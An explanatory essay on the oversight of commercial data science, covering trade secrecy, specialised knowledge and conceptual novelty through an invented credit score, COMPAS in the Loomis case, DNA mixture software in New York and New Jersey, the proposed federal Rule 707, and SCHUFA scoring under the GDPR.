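# Why commercial data science is hard to oversee: trade secrets, specialised knowledge and conceptual novelty

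## Why commercial data science is hard to check

Commercial analytics is companies' use of data and statistical or machine-learning models to predict, score or decide. Banks use it to choose borrowers and to estimate how much they could lose on their own trades. Software firms sell courts estimates of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and they sell hospitals alarms meant to warn that a patient is about to fall gravely ill. Employers buy rankings of job applicants. Most people affected by these systems did not choose them, and they can be denied a loan or a job because of a wrong number.

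Checking a commercial data science system means finding out how it works and how often it goes wrong. Very often, the people with good reason to check a system cannot do so, and the system is then said to be opaque to them. Opacity is always relative to a person. The engineer who built a model may understand it perfectly well while the director who approves it, or the customer affected by its results, does not.

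### From data to decision

An invented lender shows the steps. It starts with records of 10,000 past loans and a note of whether each borrower repaid. For every borrower it holds two facts. One is m, the number of payments the borrower missed in the year before the loan. The other is s, a figure the lender calls "steadiness": the share of the borrower's phone calls that went to the same five people. A computer program tries out weights for the two facts and keeps the weights that make the recorded repayments and defaults most probable. Statisticians call this fitting, and the fitted model looks like this:

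z = −2 + 0.7m − 1.5s

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line only converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the score. A careful lender would now test the formula on loans that were not used to fit it, a step known as validation.

A lender needs a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 80 euros and a default costs it 600. Lending to someone with default probability p is profitable on average if 80(1 − p) is larger than 600p, which means p is below about 11.8%. An applicant with one missed payment and a steadiness of 0.6 scores 10.0% and gets the loan. Another applicant with the same payment record but a steadiness of 0.4 scores 13.0%, so the lender turns her down.

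The cut-off is a business choice, and it largely determines the system's error profile, meaning how its mistakes divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and between groups of people. The lender sees only part of that profile, because its accounts show which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. However open its files are, it cannot directly count its wrongful refusals unless it deliberately makes some loans that its own rule forbids.

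### Three sources of opacity

The first source of opacity is trade secrecy. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot check whether the decision was sound, because the lender keeps its formula secret and she has only the refusal letter.

Suppose the lender publishes everything. She now has two lines of algebra and a file of old loans. Judging whether the weight of −1.5 reflects a real pattern or an accident of this sample takes specialised knowledge, meaning training in statistics, computing or the field of use (here, lending). People without that training cannot judge even a fully disclosed system.

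So she finds a statistician, who reruns the fitting, tries the formula on fresh loans, and reports that it predicts default about as well as the lender believes. She still cannot tell the applicant whether steadiness is a proper thing to score. The score may reflect reliable habits, or it may reflect having a big family nearby and mark down salespeople and recent immigrants. No accepted test establishes what a steadiness figure measures, the law has no settled category for it, and lenders have no common practice to compare it with. This problem is conceptual novelty, which means that what a system measures or does is new.

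Removing the obstacles in a different order would not help either. Even if statisticians agreed on how to test steadiness, the applicant would still need the formula and the loan records before anyone could run the test.

At least one company has used a measure like steadiness. The Oxford mathematician Peter Grindrod, in *Beyond Privacy and Exposure*, describes how Cignifi rated people for small loans from a few weeks of their mobile phone records. It sorted users into segments by when, how often and how regularly they called, texted and used data, then judged each person by the default rate of their segment. It did not use the text of messages or specific locations. Its projects, including one in Brazil in 2010 and 2011, aimed to lend to people with no credit history, for whom the new measure may have been the only route to a loan. Novelty makes a system harder to check, but it isn't evidence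 that the system is bad.

### What counts as a trade secret

The European Union had no common definition of a trade secret until 2016, according to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026). That year, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (European Parliament and Council, 2016) defined a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

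American federal law is similar. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must derive independent economic value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means. Formulas, programs and codes can all qualify. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for juries, divides the test into three elements that closely match the European ones.

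The lender's weights easily qualify as trade secrets in both the United States and Europe, because rivals do not know them and would like to, and the lender keeps them on a locked server. A formula that misjudges many applicants qualifies as readily as an accurate one, provided competitors would find it valuable. Even a damaging internal test report may qualify in Europe, because the directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would undermine the holder's business interests or ability to compete.

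Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires disclosure. Under the United States Code's *Specification* section, an inventor seeking a patent must file a written description full, clear and exact enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return for making this knowledge public, the inventor gets an exclusive right for a limited time, generally 20 years. A trade secret needs no registration and has no time limit, according to a comparison by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. But its protection is weaker, because the owner cannot stop a rival who develops the same thing independently or works it out by reverse engineering, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

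A lender's scoring model is easy to keep secret. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but can't do the same with a formula that runs on the lender's own server. European law permits anyone to observe, study and test a publicly available product, though a contract can rule out reverse engineering. An applicant who receives one refusal, however, has very little to test.

Trade secrets can still be scrutinised. The European Parliament and Council left in place any rule that requires companies, for reasons of public interest, to disclose secrets to the public, authorities or courts. Judges must dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct to protect the general public interest. In lawsuits over the misuse of secrets, a court can limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Trade secret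 law mainly prohibits taking secrets, and it stops a checker who has no other legal right to the information. Where a person has a right to an explanation, courts must balance that right against the protection of trade secrets, as they did in cases about credit scores in Austria and Germany.

### Unreadable models and new ideas

The best-known account of why machine learning is hard to check is Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine learning at scale. By the last she meant that a large model can combine so many inputs, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that a trained reader with the code still cannot follow it. The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone still uses much the same division in his June 2026 essay *The Black Box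 is Usually a Choice*, and he proposes a different response to each cause: having someone test the reason for secrecy, having experts interpret what non-experts cannot, and making whatever partial disclosure technical complexity allows.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows a distinction between two forms of unreadability from the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A model has training opacity when experts cannot tell how the data produced its internal settings, and inference opacity when they cannot tell why it turns a given input into a given output.

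Conceptual novelty is different from technical difficulty. The steadiness score takes only school algebra and a pocket calculator to work out, and all of its novelty lies in the idea. Nobody can follow the internal arithmetic of a neural network that reads handwritten postcodes, but the task is old and everyone agrees on what a right answer looks like, so a clerk with a stack of envelopes can measure the network's error rate in an afternoon.

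Grindrod observes that where regulation is heavy or people have a right to challenge a decision, analysts must use simple forms, namely logistic regression (the type of formula the invented lender uses) and score cards. This addresses the problem of unreadable models but not that of new concepts, because a score card can include steadiness as easily as missed payments.

*What Is Computer Ethics?*, by the philosopher James Moor (1985), explains why new concepts make checking difficult. Moor argued that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, for which policies are missing or look inadequate. He called this gap a policy vacuum. He thought that applying an ethical theory to the case usually fails to fill it, because a conceptual vacuum tends to underlie it. A problem that looks clear at first turns out to be a "conceptual muddle", and someone has to work out a coherent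 framework before anyone can write a sensible policy.

Moor was writing about computing in general, four decades ago, but his argument extends naturally to checking scores. A steadiness score could be seen as a financial record, a communication record, or a description of someone's friends and family. A regulator who sees it as credit data will ask whether it is accurate, while one who sees it as a stand-in for family structure or national origin will ask whether a lender should have it at all. Until someone settles that question, people may still disagree about the score even if its validation report is flawless.

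Grindrod separates empirical models, which summarise the patterns in a sample, from substantive models, which the analyst constrains to fit a theory. Data can contradict a substantive model, and people can then learn from its failure. An empirical model contains no claim beyond the sample and the assumption that the future will resemble it. The lender's formula is empirical. If it predicts well, the pattern held in those loans, but a critic still has no theory of steadiness to refute.

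### Checking from outside and from inside

External scrutiny comes from courts, regulators, customers, researchers and the people the firm scores. Internal scrutiny comes from the firm's own managers, validators, auditors and board. Secrecy mainly impedes external scrutiny, although it may also prevent a company from examining a model it buys from a vendor. Both kinds of scrutiny can fail when reviewers lack training or when no accepted test exists.

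Grindrod worked in commercial analytics and says that his paper, finished in 2016, leans towards the commercial point of view, which makes it a useful insider's account. He defends confidentiality on the grounds that companies collect and maintain their data at their own, sometimes great, expense, that their methods may set them apart from competitors, and that they have obligations to shareholders and lenders. If a firm's revenue depends on its data, he argues, publication would be reckless. Commentators who read secrecy as a sign of guilt are therefore often wrong. He adds that most analytics in a business such as a supermarket chain supports strategic decisions about pricing or store formats and doesn't require customers' names.

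He also thinks that fear of scandal restrains companies more than academics suppose, and he cites the damage to Volkswagen from its emissions software. But Volkswagen had used the software to cheat for years before it suffered that damage. Scandal depends on exposure, so the fear of it restrains companies least where their systems are hardest to see into. The supermarket argument is fair for supermarkets, but it does not extend to a lender whose formula turns down an individual applicant.

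Grindrod acknowledges that secrecy creates problems for the firm itself. He writes that proprietary analytics are rarely benchmarked except by putting them into practice against competitors, and that it is hard to manage technical teams that may "bamboozle their superiors". He offers no figures for either claim, so both rest on his experience, but they are plausible. When an academic oversells a method, rivals can try it on their own data. Secrecy prevents that check inside a company, and the manager who approves the work may have no independent way of telling a good model from a confident presentation. At large banks, independent model validation is meant to fill this gap.

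Models also become harder to check over time. Grindrod notes that once analysts have found and calibrated a model, others usually apply it blindly, without the know-how of the people who made it and possibly without their assumptions. He suggests keeping a log book for each model that records its discovery, calibration and every later use, so that its history can be traced the way a food label traces meat back to the farm. Log books are most needed when a model has passed through many hands and no single person or team can give a full account of it.

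Research outside business supports this. *Locating Ethics in Data Science*, by the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, draws on studies of how biological and biomedical data are shared through databases. Hundreds of people with different skills may make decisions about a single dataset, often without knowing one another. Researchers who take data from linked databases often cannot reconstruct the judgments that shaped it, and typically have no interest in doing so. A company has a hierarchy that scattered laboratories lack, so it could in principle require the log book. But Leonelli's work suggests that one expert can rarely supply all the specialised knowledge needed, because it is divided among the person who chose the data format, the person who fitted the model and the person who knows the field.

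On Grindrod's account, regulators cannot always see the practice itself when both the data and the methods are confidential. They look instead at who is doing the work and why, and at the outcomes for customers and competition. This approach is sensible but limited. A regulator who counts a lender's refusals by age or nationality may well find a pattern worth pursuing, but the counts will not show which refusals were mistakes, because the refused applicants never had a loan to repay.

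### Is any system really inscrutable?

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that much of the talk about black boxes rests on a category error. People build software for a purpose. Before using it, they decide that it is fit for that purpose, and they must have some reason for that decision. Others can examine the reason even if nobody can trace the arithmetic behind each output. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that when users and overseers cannot examine a system, the cause is the power and choices of those who control it.

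Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without examining its inner workings. The intensional way is to study its design: what the makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected, what tests they ran and what counted as passing. The extensional way is to study its inputs, outputs and results in the world. He argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for either. He is equally doubtful about explaining each decision to the person affected, since an explanation can sound plausible when the output is wrong. He calls it malpractice for a company to just run a learning program on a mass of data with no account of why the result should work.

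A recent American dispute partly supports his view. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to Cofone, managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and a Senate investigation found that refusals of such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to the lawsuit against the company, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, but about nine in ten of the appealed refusals were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so nine in ten is not an estimate of the overall error rate. It was still a strong warning, and people could understand it without knowing how the model worked. But the figures were in the company's own records, and outsiders had to wait until March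 2026 for a federal court to order UnitedHealth to produce internal policies, training materials and other documents.

Kroll concedes that information about a system's design almost always exists, but that the outsiders who need it for review generally don't have it. His argument is therefore strongest against a company that cites complexity when it is really keeping a secret. It is weaker against a lack of specialised knowledge. If somebody judged the system fit for use, there is a person to question, but that person may not have a good answer, particularly if they were one of the bamboozled superiors Grindrod describes.

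Conceptual novelty gives Kroll the most trouble. He imagines a credit model that finds a correlation between the quality of borrowers' clothes and their income. He says that critical evaluation should reject the correlation, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Most readers will agree at once because they already know what clothes are and how they relate to repaying a debt. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about steadiness. An investigator could read the minutes of the meeting where the lender judged its formula fit for use, but the lender would have made up the standard of fitness it applied.

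## Secret software in criminal trials

Software vendors have claimed trade secrecy in criminal cases, and many American judges have accepted the claim, even though a defendant ought to be better placed than a rejected borrower to check a company's software. Criminal courts can order companies to produce documents, and the US Constitution gives defendants a right to answer the evidence against them.

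### A risk score at sentencing

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on one such claim in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, which together carried up to seventeen and a half years in prison. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with results attached from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview.

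The judge saw a bar chart that scored Loomis from one to ten on pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. All three scores were high. The printout also listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his twelve arrests. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation anyway, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

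Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor Loomis knew how the program weighed the answers. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used a defendant's sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared each offender with others of the same sex.

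The justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis had the same printout as the judge, could check the 21 answers, and could argue that other facts contradicted the score. The sentencing judge also said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether the score was accurate.

They did restrict its use. A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Every background report that contains a score must also carry five warnings:

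- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, who decide on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

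These warnings are of little use to a judge, who cannot correct for an error in the score without knowing its direction or size. The safest response would be to ignore the score, yet the court held that judges may find it useful.

Besides being secret, COMPAS was hard for the court to understand. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down over her objection.

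Checking the answers also protects a defendant less than the court supposed. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. A parole board turned him down after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a wrong answer on his form, but without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers, he could not show how much the error had raised his score.

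### What journalists found without the formula

Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, ProPublica journalists published a test of COMPAS that did not require Northpointe's cooperation (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, and counted who faced a new charge within two years. They treated a score of five or above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

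| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Had a medium or high score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

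Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk by COMPAS. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated a far larger share of white than black defendants low risk. After ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77% more likely to get one for violent reoffending.

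Northpointe disputed the analysis. Its researchers pointed to the comparison in the table's last row, which shows that COMPAS's medium and high risk ratings were right about equally often for both races. On this view, a judge can read a score of seven the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two findings go together. For any group, the false alarm rate (the share of non-reoffenders with a worrying score) is a product:

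false alarm rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (false alarms ÷ correct alarms) × (share of reoffenders with a worrying score)

Suppose a score's second and third factors were the same for both races, at 0.630 and 0.626, the averages for all 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's data. The first factor is 1.059 for black defendants and 0.649 for white defendants, because a larger share of the black defendants reoffended. The false alarm rates would then be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear even with a score that treats the groups alike in Northpointe's sense. An imperfect score cannot equalise every kind of error when the groups reoffend at different rates.

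Publishing the formula would not have ended this dispute, which is about what makes a score fair. There was no accepted standard for that in 2016. The formula also would not show how much the records reflect crime rather than where police make arrests.

ProPublica published its data, so outsiders could check its analysis. *Predicting Crime*, an online lesson in data analysis, guides readers through reproducing the main table. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The overall reoffending rate was therefore 45% instead of about 36%. This inflates the first and last rows of the table, but the two middle rows still hold. Using data from the same county, Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, found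 that COMPAS overstated the risk of Hispanic defendants.

### Trying to rebuild COMPAS

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, went further and tried to infer parts of the formula. They plotted defendants' scores against their ages and found that the lowest scores at each age formed a curve that fell as age increased. They took this curve to be the contribution of age alone, since the defendants on it presumably had almost nothing else counting against them.

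The curve contradicted Northpointe's published description, in which the score changed with age in a straight line. It also weakened part of ProPublica's case. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, and the three researchers argued that ProPublica had handled age too simply. Once they subtracted the curve and accounted for criminal history, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

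They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and suspected that staff often miscompute COMPAS scores. Outsiders can't confirm this by reconstructing the formula, because a strange score might come from a typing error, an answer missing from the public data, or a part of the formula that nobody has guessed. Only someone with the formula and the original form can tell which.

Researchers were long unsure even which inputs COMPAS used. Many believed that its risk score drew on all 137 items in the questionnaire, until the company, by then renamed Equivant, stated in 2018 that it used six. The company was responding to Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had shown that a rule using only age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which was correct roughly two times in three. The formula may still have had commercial value, but courts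 gained little accuracy by accepting a secret formula over this simple rule.

A state that buys COMPAS can run the same kind of test on its own offenders. New York did so and judged the accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, researchers testing the program for California's corrections department could not recommend it for use with individuals. The results were better in 2010, when the general scale met the conventional standard for such tools, though the violence scale did not. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 but had still not completed a validation study when the court ruled on Loomis in 2016, although trade secrecy did not prevent it from doing one.

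### How software weighs mixed DNA

Outcomes eventually show whether a risk score was right on average. DNA software is harder to check, because in a real case nobody has an independent record of who touched a gun, for example.

Forensic laboratories test about twenty places in a person's DNA where a short pattern repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and everyone has two numbers at each place, one from each parent. Suppose a stain contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one place the victim has 12 and 14, and the stain shows 12, 14, 16 and 17. The other person must have 16 and 17, which are also the suspect's numbers.

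An analyst now compares two explanations. If the suspect left the stain, the result is certain, so its probability is 1. If a stranger left it, the stranger must happen to have a 16 and a 17. The probability of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04, when 10% of the copies in the population are 16s and 20% are 17s. Dividing 1 by 0.04 gives a likelihood ratio of 25, which means the result is 25 times as probable if the suspect left the stain as it is if a stranger did. The tested places vary more or less independently, so analysts multiply their ratios. Five places like this one give a combined ratio of about 9.8 million.

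That figure is not the odds of guilt. If ten million people could have left the stain and no other evidence pointed to the suspect, a ratio of 9.8 million would make the odds roughly even.

Real samples are often faint, and some numbers fail to show up. Suppose the stain shows only 12, 14 and 16. The suspect's 17 is missing, either because his DNA isn't in the stain or because the sample was too weak. The software has to include an assumed chance that a copy fails to show up, and that assumption can change which side the evidence favours. Suppose also that the victim's DNA always shows and that 12s and 14s together make up 30% of the copies in the population. If each of the other person's copies has a 20% chance of not showing up, the likelihood ratio is about 2.1, which counts slightly against the suspect. If the chance is 2%, the ratio is about 0.28, which counts in his favour.

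Programs that do this for complicated mixtures are called probabilistic genotyping software. They also have to make assumptions about how many people contributed, how much DNA each left and which faint signals are noise.

### A hidden function in New York's software

New York City's medical examiner built one of these programs, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in 2010. The laboratory is a public body with no competitors, but it too refused to show defendants the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Prosecutors used the results in more than 1,300 cases.

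In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to a defendant's expert under a protective order, which barred him from sharing it. The expert, software engineer Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function. At some of the tested places, if the repeat numbers in the sample were common enough, the program discarded the data for that place and continued without it. The laboratory had added this function after state regulators approved the tool. Caproni lifted the protective order in 2017 at ProPublica's request, and the code became public.

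The effect on a defendant can be large because the ratios multiply. If a program discards the place with a ratio of 0.28 in the example above, the combined figure more than triples. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews, with Adams and others, ran the laboratory's own validation samples with and without the function. The function was triggered in 104 of 439 samples and biased the results towards including people whose DNA was not there.

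These findings show that defence lawyers had for years been cross-examining witnesses about a calculation that differed from the one regulators had approved. They do not establish that any particular person was wrongly imprisoned, and the laboratory stood by its tool.

### Access to TrueAllele

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors wanted to use DNA results from TrueAllele, a program that Cybergenetics sells. Pickett's lawyers asked to examine the source code before a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for its results to be admitted as evidence.

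Cybergenetics objected that the code was a trade secret. Its founder added that the program had 170,000 lines and that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. The company offered to let the expert inspect the code if the expert took only handwritten notes and accepted a million dollars of liability for any leak. Pickett's lawyers replied that no expert would agree to those terms. The trial judge sided with the company.

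The appeals court reversed that decision. Judges elsewhere had relied heavily on a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, where the court reasoned that scientists can validate a program without its code. According to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges found this reasoning unsound and called the line of cases built on it a "house of cards". They cited past failures in other software. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that the judges concluded that software is "not immune from error" and that fairness required access to the code.

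To get access to the code, a defendant must show a particular need for it, and the trial judge must consider how well expert evidence supports the request, how specific it is and what safeguards are available. The judges insisted that a protective order have "teeth", and listed suspension of a professional licence and prosecution for criminal contempt among the possible penalties for a leak. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic had filed a brief for Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity. The brief (Upturn, 2020) argued for independent review by someone on the defence side, and the clinic welcomed the ruling in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021).

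Supporters of TrueAllele protested that the judges had ignored many validation studies. A rival vendor, STRmix (2021), complained that several of the briefs misdescribed its product. But a federal court in Pennsylvania also ordered Cybergenetics to show its code to a defendant, Lafon Ellis, and LexBlog noted that New Jersey was not alone in reconsidering the question.

Pickett's proposed reviewer was again Nathaniel Adams. Few people can read probabilistic genotyping code and are willing to testify about it for the defence, so a right of access helps a defendant much less if their lawyer cannot find or pay one of them.

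### Wexler's argument against the privilege

An evidentiary privilege lets someone withhold relevant information from a court. One such privilege covers lawyers' conversations with clients, and several American states recognise another for trade secrets. In 2015 a California appeals court relied on the state's trade secret privilege to let Cybergenetics withhold TrueAllele's code from Martell Chubbs, who faced a murder charge.

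Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. The privilege gives a vendor more protection against a defendant than trade secret law gives it against a competitor. Trade secret law prohibits only improper taking, so even a competitor may reverse-engineer a product. A defendant's expert who reads code under a court order has done nothing improper and has no product to sell.

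She compares criminal trials with lawsuits between companies, where judges routinely make one company show its secrets to the other's lawyers and experts under a protective order, even though a leak would go straight to a competitor. She sees no reason to treat a criminal defendant as a greater danger. Her proposal would only stop vendors from withholding relevant evidence altogether. Judges could still refuse requests for irrelevant material and impose protective orders.

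The vendors first argue that disclosure would harm them commercially. Published code cannot be made secret again, one program may be used in hundreds of trials, and an expert who has read the code might later work for a rival. The worry is legitimate, but it is a better argument for strict protective orders than for refusing disclosure. STRmix's developers have let defence experts read its code under confidentiality agreements, and the program still sells widely. The million-dollar liability clause suggests that Cybergenetics also thought a contract could manage the risk, though its terms made a serious review unlikely.

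Their second reply, that testing a program on samples from known contributors reveals more than reading its code, deserves more weight. A reviewer can read thousands of lines without learning how often the program is wrong. Kroll has similar doubts about the value of publishing source code.

Likelihood ratios also allow an unusually good test of a program without access to its code. If the program calculates them correctly, at most one in a thousand people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in a million should get a ratio of a million or more. A laboratory can mix DNA from volunteers, compare the mixture with a million profiles of non-contributors, and count how many reach each ratio. If 5,000 of them get a ratio of 1,000 or more, the program overstates the evidence.

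But direct counting of this kind cannot reach the ratios in the trillions that prosecutors sometimes present. A test also covers only the program version and kinds of sample that the testers used. The New York laboratory had validated its tool, and its validation samples contained the evidence of the problem, but nobody outside knew to look for it until Adams had read the code.

Outsiders also cannot always see the tests. A 2021 draft review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that too little data was public for anyone to assess independently how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is.

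Two validated programs can also give very different results for the same evidence. William Thompson, a specialist in forensic evidence, reported in 2023 on a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. Both results supported the explanation that the person in question had not contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. The programs can differ this much without either having a bug, because a likelihood ratio depends on a model of how DNA behaves in a faint mixture, and specialists have not agreed on one. An expert has to examine how both programs work to find out which assumptions produced the gap.

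This evidence supports Wexler's position on the privilege more than the vendors', though the vendors are right that code alone is not enough. Outcome testing can be informative when public records are good, as with COMPAS, but testers who don't know what a program does can miss a fault, as happened with the New York software.

### The stalled federal rule

When an expert witness relies on software, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the underlying method to be reliable. That rule does not clearly apply if a party presents the output through a technician who only ran the program. Federal rulemakers have spent three years on this gap, and the proposed Rule 707 would extend the same standard to such evidence.

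The proposal attracted 59 written comments by its deadline in February 2026. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad. Others thought it was too early for a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

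Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the revised draft that followed. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Validation tests, the evidence vendors prefer, would count, but usually not by themselves. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether independent evaluators can get access to the system and whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why it works.

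The committee declined to advance the draft in May 2026. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee above it agreed in June and sent the proposal back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, the advisers scheduled an October meeting in Boston, with a symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

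Rule 707 would have changed little for Loomis or Pickett, even if it had been in effect. Both were in state courts, which can adopt the federal rules but do not have to. The federal evidence rules mostly do not apply at sentencing, which is when the court used COMPAS in Loomis's case. An expert usually presents TrueAllele results to the jury, so Rule 702 would already govern them. The draft regulates what a party may present but does not give a defendant a right to the code.

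The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano introduced in Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024, would have given defendants that right. It would have abolished the trade secret privilege against criminal defendants in federal courts and set up a federal testing programme for forensic software. All three versions expired without passing. In May 2026 the rules committees' chief counsel, Carolyn Dubay, told the evidence advisers, including Judge Caproni, that no pending bill would directly affect the Rules of Evidence.

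## Credit scores in Austria and Germany

Loomis had no right to learn how COMPAS weighed his answers, but people in the European Union have a right to an explanation when an automated decision denies them a loan or a phone contract. Courts in Austria and Germany have argued for years about how much a credit agency must reveal under that right. In March 2026 Germany's main agency, SCHUFA, published the points that make up its score.

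### A formula protected as a secret

A credit agency collects records of how people pay their debts and bills, turns them into a score, and sells the score to banks, phone companies and online shops. The German agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

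SCHUFA's old base score was a percentage. According to the Bayreuth regional court's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a score of 95%, for example, placed a person in a group that overall met its payment obligations at that rate. SCHUFA then adjusted the score for the inquiring company's industry and the type of transaction. Both steps were fully automated.

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on how much SCHUFA had to reveal about a score. The court dismissed the claim of a woman who had at first failed to get car finance because SCHUFA gave out wrong information (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014). It reasoned that a scoring method should normally be protected as a business secret when its forecasts make it commercially valuable, because competitors who knew the details could copy it. SCHUFA had to tell people which data about them it used, but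 not how much each item counted.

The ruling let people find false entries, such as a stranger's unpaid bill, but not flaws in how the score weighted the entries. Glenn Rodríguez faced the same difficulty with his COMPAS form in New York.

### Who makes the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to face a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

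*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German case law, describes how banks and SCHUFA each told refused customers that the other was responsible. The bank pointed to SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank made the decision.

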